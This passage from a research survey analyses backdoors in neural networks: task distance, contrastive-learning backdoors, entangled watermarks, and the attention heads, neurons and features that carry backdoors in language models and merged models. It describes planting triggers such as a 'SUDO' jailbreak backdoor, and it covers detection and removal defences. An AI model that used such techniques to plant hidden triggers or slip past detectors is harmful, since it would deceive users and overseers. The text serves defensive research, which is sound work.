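It seems natural to expect more sharing when the backdoor resembles the main task. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, defined a measure of that resemblance. They describe a task by a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, and measure the distance between two tasks $D$ and $D'$ as

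$$d(D, D') = \sup_{h}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,h(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\,h(x,y)\Big],$$

where $h$ can be any function with values between 0 and 1. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if a perfect judge could always tell which one a pair came from.

In their comparison, $D$ is what a benign model should do, and $D'$ is what the backdoored model should do on both clean and triggered inputs. They divide the distance between $D$ and $D'$ by the probability of the inputs the backdoor targets and by $\beta$, the weight the attacker gives to triggered inputs. With $\beta = 0.1$, the attacker poisons one image for every ten ordinary images in the attacked class.

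The normalised distance predicts how easily a defender can tell backdoored models from benign ones. Tang and colleagues trained 800 benign models and 4,800 backdoored ones, using six attacks on four datasets. For each combination of attack and dataset, they measured detectability as the best accuracy among six detectors, rescaled so that chance was 0 and perfect detection was 1. The correlation between distance and detectability was 0.98. However, most of the attacks had distances close to 1 and only two had much lower values, so a few groups of points largely determine this correlation. More convincingly, the correlation was again 0.98 when Tang and colleagues varied the distance of their own attack over nine settings.

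The distance itself depends heavily on how unnatural the triggered images are. Let $\kappa$ be how many times more probable the targeted clean images are than their triggered versions in ordinary data. Tang and colleagues' theorem implies that the normalised distance is at least

$$\frac{1}{Z} - \frac{1}{\kappa\beta},$$

where $Z$ is close to 1 if the attacker targets a small part of the data. For BadNets they estimated $\kappa$ at about 400, which puts the distance above 0.96 whatever the network has learned. Their estimates must also be rough. For the two attacks with low distances, the formula gives minimums of about 0.8 and 0.5, but they reported 0.67 and 0.37.

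A large task distance can therefore occur even when the backdoor and the main task share many weights. The Composite attack mixes two ordinary photographs into one image, so its trigger consists of features that the main task already uses. Such mixtures are very rare in ordinary data, and Tang and colleagues gave the attack the largest possible distance, 1.00. Yet it had the smallest gradient angle of all the attacks in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so task distance is misleading for the attack where we'd most expect the two tasks to share weights.

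Tang and colleagues did connect their measure to weights. Using a linear approximation and setting $\beta = 1/\kappa$, they derived the bound

$$\|\theta_{\text{bd}} - \theta_{\text{benign}}\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa\sqrt{mL}}{\|\Phi(X)\|_2}\,\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the distance before they divide by $\beta$, $\Phi(X)$ contains the output gradients for $m$ inputs and $L$ is the number of classes. A more distinctive backdoor needs a larger minimum change in the weights. But the bound concerns only the size of the change. Moving an idle weight by 1 and moving an essential main-task weight by 1 count the same, so it can't show how much the tasks overlap.

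The detector ABS looks for a single neuron that can switch the network's answer to the target class. On CIFAR-10 it identified BadNets models perfectly, but its accuracy was only 59% to 63% for Composite and two other attacks, where guessing would give 50%. Tang and colleagues suggest that these three attacks influence many neurons, none of which is decisive alone. A backdoor can be spread over many neurons without using any that the main task needs.

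Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that, under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell certain backdoored weights from clean ones.

### Training without labels

In ordinary poisoned training, a network can predict the attacker's label from the trigger alone. Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels, so the attacker has to link the trigger to the target class through the images themselves. The encoder learns to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and dissimilar features to different images, and a separate classifier later uses those features.

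Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, compared backdoors in the two kinds of training. In most of their attacks, they added triggers only to images that really belonged to the target class, and poisoned 1% of the data. To measure how far the features mixed, they sampled 800 images from each class and 800 poisoned images. For each of 1,000 other clean images of the target class, they then found its $k$ nearest neighbours among the sampled features. The entanglement ratio for the poisoned group is

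$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{x}\frac{\text{number of poisoned images among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } x}{k}.$$

With supervised training, poisoned images were about as rare among the neighbours as images from an unrelated class. With contrastive training, they were much more common. For MoCo, one of the three contrastive methods, they made up about 31% of the neighbours on CIFAR-100, roughly the same share as genuine images of the target class. Random mixing would give about 1%, since there were 101 groups of equal size. The share was also high with other encoder architectures and when the trigger was a patch instead of a frequency pattern.

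Li, Pang and colleagues think the backdoor needs main-task features here, because the trigger gives the poisoned images something in common, while the objects in them connect those images to the target class. If so, too strong a trigger should fail because it would drown out the objects, and their results matched this. With SimCLR, another contrastive method, a patch five pixels wide gave an ASR of 57%, but one ten pixels wide gave only 0.1%. As their frequency trigger grew stronger, the entanglement ratio rose and fell with the ASR. Supervised attacks, by contrast, kept working as the trigger grew stronger.

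They also truncated a SimCLR encoder at several depths and trained a classifier on the features at each cut. From the earliest cut to the latest, clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1% and the ASR from 15.2% to 86.4%. They took this as a sign that the tasks are intertwined throughout the encoder. However, two separate sets of channels, each refining its own signal layer by layer, would produce the same pattern.

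Pruning gives better evidence about whether the weights overlap. Fine-pruning the last layer of a supervised network removed the backdoor after about 240 deletions, with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive network, clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) fell at a similar pace, and removing the backdoor required deleting almost the whole layer. CLP, which deletes channels with high Lipschitz bounds throughout a network, was much more effective. With a suitable threshold, it cut the contrastive backdoor's ASR to 14.3% and left clean accuracy at 80.4%, a loss of about five points.

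These two results fit the earlier example in which $c$ and $t$ feed into one feature. The tasks are hard to separate at the last layer, where their features have merged, but some channels elsewhere carry the trigger's signal and are less important to the main task. These channels are harder to isolate than in a supervised network. CLP's threshold worked between 1.8 and 6.5 standard deviations for the supervised backdoor, but only between 2.2 and 3.0 for the contrastive one.

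### Overlap trained on purpose

Some model owners want a backdoor that can't be removed, so that it can serve as a watermark. The owner can later present the trigger to a suspected copy to show that it came from her model. An ordinary watermark tends to disappear when a thief uses the model to label ordinary inputs and trains a copy on those labels, because the trigger never appears in the training data.

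Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, attributed this to a split inside the network. They trained a network with 32 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, using a white square as the trigger. Ordinary and watermarked digits activated mostly different neurons, and watermarked digits activated fewer of them. A larger network showed the same pattern.

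They also constructed a network to show that sharing a neuron isn't enough to save the mark. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and its task is to output 1 when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. The watermark makes it output 1 when $x_2 = -1$. With $R(z) = \max(0, z)$, the network computes the score

$$s = R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 1$$

and outputs 1 if $s$ is positive. On ordinary inputs the third neuron equals $x_2 + 2$, so $s = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, as the task requires. On the watermark $s = x_1$, which is positive except at the very edge of the range. Deleting the third neuron would raise every ordinary score by at least 2 and ruin the main task.

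A different edit removes only the watermark. It lowers the second neuron's weight from 2 to 1, sets the third neuron's weight to 0 and changes the constant from 1 to $-1$. Every ordinary score stays the same, but on the watermark $s$ becomes $x_1 - 1$, which is never positive. In Jia and colleagues' example, the thief's training led to much the same solution. As in the earlier two-weight classifier, the backdoor has its own direction in weight space even though it involves a neuron that the main task needs.

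To bind the tasks more tightly, Jia and colleagues trained the network to give watermarked images and genuine images of the target class similar features. They used the soft nearest neighbour loss,

$$\mathrm{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\; g_j=g_i} e^{-\|z_i-z_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-\|z_i-z_k\|^2/T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the features of image $i$, $g_i$ says whether it is watermarked or genuine, and $T$ controls how much distant images count. The fraction is close to 1 when each image's neighbours come from its own group, which makes the loss close to 0. If two groups of equal size mix completely, the fraction is about one half and the loss about 0.69. Most uses of a loss try to lower it, but here training raises it while still teaching the network to classify both kinds of image.

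Watermarking lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by 0.81 percentage points on average. Stolen copies gave the owner's chosen answer on more than 38% of the watermarked inputs, compared with less than 10% for the best earlier method. The owner could claim ownership with 95% confidence using fewer than 100 queries. The thief had trained the copies only on the model's answers to ordinary inputs, so those answers must have carried some of the watermark. This is good evidence that the watermark and main tasks were linked in behaviour.

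Jia and colleagues argue that the watermark and the main task share parameters, so a thief who removes the watermark must lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. Their loss acts on features, though, and the network could satisfy it with a separate trigger detector that feeds into the target class's features. A thief who found and deleted that detector might lose very little accuracy. Liu and colleagues' speech recogniser, described earlier, in which the backdoor and the main task share neurons, provides a more direct measure of how much accuracy is lost when shared neurons are pruned.

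## Backdoor components in language models and merged models

Most of the pruning and unlearning results so far come from small image classifiers trained from scratch. Language models such as Llama-2-7B have billions of weights, and attackers usually add a backdoor by briefly fine-tuning a model that can already write, translate and refuse requests. The backdoor can reuse abilities that the main task also needs, which might make backdoor weights harder to separate from main-task weights.

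A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token on its own. Both add their outputs to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. Researchers have looked for backdoors in the attention heads, the MLPs and the residual stream.

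### Attention heads

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, to plant three kinds of backdoor. One made the model give a fixed refusal when a request began with "Current year: 2024". Another changed the label the model gave to a news article. The third was a jailbreak in which the word "SUDO" made the model comply with harmful requests.

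Their method, BkdAttr, looks for the attention heads responsible:

1. Run triggered inputs through the model and record the average output $\bar a_{ij}$ of head $j$ in layer $i$ at the last token.
2. Run a clean input $x$, replace that head's output with $\bar a_{ij}$, and measure how much more likely the backdoor answer $y'$ becomes:

$$\mathrm{CIE}_{ij} = P(y'\mid x,\ a_{ij}=\bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}.$$

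3. Average this score over many clean inputs, then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered inputs and measure the ASR.

The exponent adjusts for the number of tokens in the answer, $|y'|$. Most of the roughly 1,000 heads scored close to zero.

Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads to make a "backdoor vector", which they subtracted from the residual stream at one layer. The table shows the ASR after each intervention. The result for the vector is from the best layer.

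| Model | Backdoor | Before (%) | 8 heads ablated (%) | 32 heads ablated (%) | Vector subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | changed label | 100.0 | 95.2 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2 | fixed refusal | 100.0 | 99.2 | 69.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2 | jailbreak | 75.8 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | changed label | 91.9 | 85.5 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | fixed refusal | 100.0 | 87.5 | 90.6 | 25.0 |
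| Qwen2.5 | jailbreak | 78.9 | 77.3 | 54.3 | 55.9 |

The abstract claims that ablating about 3% of the heads reduces the ASR by over 90%, and *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a retitled version of the paper, repeats the claim. But ablating 32 heads, about 3% of the total, had that effect in only two of the six cases.

The vector worked better. Adding it to clean inputs also set off the backdoor, with an ASR between 27% and 100%, while vectors built from random heads had very little effect. So the selected heads carry a signal that controls the backdoor. This signal is a direction in the model's activations, not in its weights like a task vector, so subtracting it doesn't show which weights the backdoor uses.

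The 2025 paper doesn't report how well the models handle ordinary requests after either intervention, so it doesn't test whether the main task needs the same heads. The score doesn't show this either, because a head can score highly by helping to produce the backdoor answer, even if it has nothing to do with the trigger. Chat models already refuse some requests, so the heads that usually produce refusals might score highly for the fixed-refusal backdoor. Repeating step 2 with the heads' average outputs during ordinary refusals would test this.

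### Ordinary answers after ablation

In a LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a researcher repeated the fixed-refusal experiments on both models and used another language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. Ablating 32 heads in Llama-2 cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 65%, but the model still refused about 99% of triggered requests. The original ASR missed many of these refusals because it counts only the exact phrase "I am sorry", and the model often wrote "We are sorry" instead.

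Subtracting the vector had a similar problem. At the layer where this produced the most good answers, Llama-2 answered 30% of triggered requests well, compared with an expected 66% for a model unaffected by the trigger. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 21% and 74%.

The researcher also ablated the heads on requests without the trigger. Both models gave more wrong answers and began to refuse harmless requests. In Qwen2.5, the decline started with two heads ablated. No setting weakened the backdoor in either model without harming ordinary answers.

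This is evidence of functional overlap, at least for the heads that BkdAttr ranks highest. A control that ablated the same number of random heads would make the evidence stronger. Setting a head to zero may also disrupt later layers that rely on its usual output, even if the head carries no information the task needs. The post suggests replacing the head's output with its average instead.

The effect of disabling a single attention head varies a lot between studies. In Yu and colleagues' tests, ablating one head never lowered the ASR by more than 15 points. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single heads in the most critical layers lowered it by 38% to 60%. The heads were disabled by making each one spread its attention evenly over earlier tokens. The paper also reports that different backdoors share critical pathways. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend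 Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) finds that many more pairs of heads have almost identical attention patterns on triggered inputs than on clean ones. A trigger can evidently affect many heads, but this finding doesn't show how many the backdoor needs.

### MLP neurons

MLPs, like attention heads, are candidates for backdoor components. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* identifies early MLPs, together with the initial token embedding, as most important for the backdoors it examines. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, also edit MLPs. Their defence, DeCNIP, targets jailbreak backdoors and doesn't need the attacker's trigger.

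DeCNIP first searches for a substitute trigger. The search starts with three exclamation marks and keeps swapping tokens to make the model's output on harmful requests more like its output on benign ones. The resulting strings look like gibberish but worked about as well as the real triggers. The search adapts GCG, a jailbreaking method that also works on models without a backdoor, so some of these strings may get past the model's safety training without using the backdoor.

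The next step compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with the substitute trigger, $A_{\text{trig}}$, with its normal level, $A_{\text{norm}}$. The normal level is the mean of its average activations on benign requests and on harmful requests without the trigger. A neuron counts as "backdoor critical" if both values are positive and

$$A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{norm}}>\eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{norm}}}{A_{\text{norm}}}>\lambda.$$

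In two of the MLP's three weight matrices, a neuron is also selected if its activation changes sign and shifts by more than $\eta$. DeCNIP then multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a damping factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where $\alpha=0$ would delete them.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks on each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. DeCNIP damped between 0.04% and 0.13% of the neurons, and the average ASR of the original triggers fell from 65% to 2.5%. The weakest result was for Llama-2, where the ASR fell from 82% to 10%. The repaired models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions. For example, Llama-2's average score for conversation fell from 6.38 to 6.19 out of ten.

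These results resemble those from the successful pruning of image classifiers, but with an even smaller share of neurons. However, Li and colleagues found that performance on all three tests collapsed when $\alpha$ was close to zero, so the ordinary tasks depended on at least some of the selected neurons. Damping seems to have worked because the backdoor required these neurons to fire strongly, while the ordinary tasks required only a weaker signal. Liu and colleagues had noted the same possibility in the speech recogniser they built with shared neurons.

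Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to suppressing neurons essential for ordinary tasks, but their experiment was designed to choose $\alpha$ and doesn't identify which neurons the tasks share. The threshold $\eta$ also tends to select neurons with large activations, and deleting any group of very active neurons might badly damage the model. A control group of equally active neurons would show whether the selected ones are special. The value of $\alpha$ also matters, but the paper's text gives the default as 0.1 while its table of settings lists 0.01, which is much closer to deletion.

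### Backdoors that change behaviour broadly

A fixed-refusal backdoor only has to make the model produce one sentence, while a jailbreak backdoor has to make it answer a different request each time. Answering those requests takes the same knowledge and fluency as answering harmless ones. Deleting these abilities would make the model useless, so a defender has to remove whatever connects the trigger to them, as with the image backdoor that turns each digit $i$ into $i+1$.

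In Li and colleagues' measurements, the first layer of Llama-2 represented harmful requests with a trigger much like those without one. By layer 31, the triggered requests were closer to benign ones. That connection may therefore let the trigger make the model treat a harmful request as harmless and then answer it as usual.

The BkdAttr results don't show that broad backdoors are harder to disable. In both models, ablating 32 heads lowered the attack success rate more for the jailbreak than for the fixed refusal. But the two rates aren't comparable. If ablation makes the model garble its answers, a garbled answer counts as a failed fixed-refusal attack but as a successful jailbreak, provided it contains no refusal phrase.

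Backdoors that switch the output language are easier to measure. The Gaperon models, trained mainly on English and French, contain harmless backdoors planted during pre-training. One three-word Latin trigger makes them continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that the heads that process these triggers overlap substantially with the heads that normally encode the output language. It gives Jaccard indices (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.18 to 0.43 across models. For lists of ten heads, that is three to six heads in common, whereas two random lists of ten from a model with 1,000 heads would share 0.1 heads on average. However, the paper's appendix gives the same values, 0.18, 0.33 and 0.43, for the overlap between French-trigger and German-trigger heads, so the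 amount of overlap with the ordinary language heads is uncertain.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens at the last token position. The middle layers carry the resulting signal in directions that ordinary tests for language miss, and the final MLP turns it into French words. Disrupting everything at the last token position can stop the backdoor but also damages normal abilities.

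Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for a smaller target. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$x \approx b+\sum_j h_j d_j,$$

where most of the $h_j$ are zero. Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature. They searched for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary requests for translation, which should rule out features that just represent French. Then they removed the features from triggered prompts and added them to ordinary English ones.

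Many features in the attention and MLP outputs detected the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch to French. Changing features in the residual stream had a much larger effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing a set of these features lowered the rate of French output by up to 79 percentage points, and adding a single one produced French in up to 95% of prompts without a trigger. For German, features detected the trigger well, but adding them rarely changed the output language, perhaps because the models' training data contained so little German.

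So a backdoor can use the model's ordinary ability to write French and still have its own signal. This resembles directional separation, but the directions are in the activations.

### Merging clean and backdoored models

Developers often combine several fine-tuned versions of one pre-trained model. The simplest method is weight averaging, which gives each weight its mean value across the $n$ versions. In terms of task vectors $\tau_i$, the merged weights are

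$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\theta_i=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tau_i.$$

Averaging a backdoored model with clean ones weakens the backdoor but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose a trigger adds 12 to the target class's score in one model. If the effect shrinks in proportion, averaging that model with five clean ones reduces the increase to 2. The attack still works on any image for which the correct class leads the target class by less than 2.

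Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, merged six CLIP image models. Two backdoored models classified aerial or satellite images, and four clean models recognised handwritten digits, house numbers, cars and textures. Even with the best existing merging method, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 70% on the backdoored models' tasks. They call this backdoor succession. The merged model also had a higher ASR on house numbers than the clean house-number model, an effect they call backdoor transfer.

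In one explanation of backdoor transfer, the weights have a task-general part, which the different models share, and task-specific parts. Merging can spread a backdoor in the task-general part to the clean models' tasks, while a backdoor in a task-specific part would stay with its own task.

This division differs from the one between main-task and backdoor weights, and it doesn't fully explain why a task-specific backdoor should stay confined to its task. The merged network uses all its weights on every image, so a weight that only the satellite model had changed is also used to read house numbers. The backdoor stays confined only if that change doesn't affect the network's output on triggered house-number images. The weight's location doesn't guarantee this, because the condition is about function, similar to weight disentanglement. A direct test would restrict the attacker's fine-tuning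 to the shared weights in one run and to the other weights in another, then compare the ASR on house numbers after merging.

Yang and colleagues' defence, Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), learns two masks. The first finds weights where the tasks interfere. The second finds weights that are sensitive to an artificial image perturbation, which stands in for the unknown trigger. DAM returns the weights under both masks to their pre-trained values and merges the remaining changes. Compared with existing merging methods, it lowered the ASR by 2 to 10 percentage points and reduced accuracy by about 1%.

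They accept that the second mask also removes some changes that are useful for the main tasks. This could mean that the tasks share weights, or only that the mask is imprecise. Resetting a weight also differs from pruning it, because a reset weight keeps its pre-trained value. If accuracy holds up after a reset, the main tasks didn't depend on fine-tuning's change to that weight, but they may still depend on the weight itself.

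### From weights to features

A defender could instead subtract the backdoor's task vector from the merged model. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, write the merged weights as

$$\theta_m=\theta_0+\Delta\theta_c+\Delta\theta_b,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the pre-trained weights and $\Delta\theta_c$ and $\Delta\theta_b$ are the clean and backdoor changes. Subtracting $\Delta\theta_b$ would leave a clean model, but the defender only has the sum. Zhu and colleagues argue that existing subtraction methods often fail to remove the backdoor without a substantial loss of accuracy, because it is hard to disentangle backdoor-related parameters from those the clean tasks need.

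Their alternative, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), adds another model to the merge. The defender fine-tunes the pre-trained model to classify images correctly despite disturbances designed to resemble the backdoor's effect on the features. If this training changes the weights by $\Delta\theta_a$, the new merged model is

$$\theta'_m=\theta_0+(1-\alpha)\Delta\theta_m+\alpha\Delta\theta_a,$$

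where $\Delta\theta_m=\Delta\theta_c+\Delta\theta_b$ and $\alpha$ is now the share given to the added model.

LFPM still edits weights, but it chooses the edit by its effect on features. It relies on an approximate regularity called cross-task linearity. When two models come from the same pre-trained model, mixing their weights gives roughly the same features in each layer as mixing their features directly:

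$$f\big((1-\alpha)\theta_i+\alpha\theta_j\big)\approx(1-\alpha)f(\theta_i)+\alpha f(\theta_j).$$

The defender can therefore train the added model so that the mixed features resist the backdoor, without having to build every mixture of weights. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in this approximation is at most

$$\tfrac12\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\theta_j-\theta_i\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ limits how sharply the features curve between the two models. The approximation is most reliable when the models are close together and the mixture is far from half and half. At $\alpha=0.1$, the bound is 36% of its value at $\alpha=0.5$.

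Zhu and colleagues report strong protection both when fine-tuning changed all the weights and when it changed only a small set of added weights. LFPM scales down $\Delta\theta_c$ and $\Delta\theta_b$ by the same factor and relies on the added model for features that work for clean images and resist the trigger, so it doesn't have to separate the backdoor from the main task. Its success would be compatible with either separate or shared weights.

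The problems with subtraction might come from a poor estimate of $\Delta\theta_b$ rather than from shared weights. In Abdelraheem and colleagues' CLIP experiments, subtracting a trigger vector taken from another model could reduce accuracy far more than subtracting one estimated on the backdoored model itself. A defender merging downloaded models usually doesn't know the trigger, so the estimate is likely to be poor even if a good direction exists.
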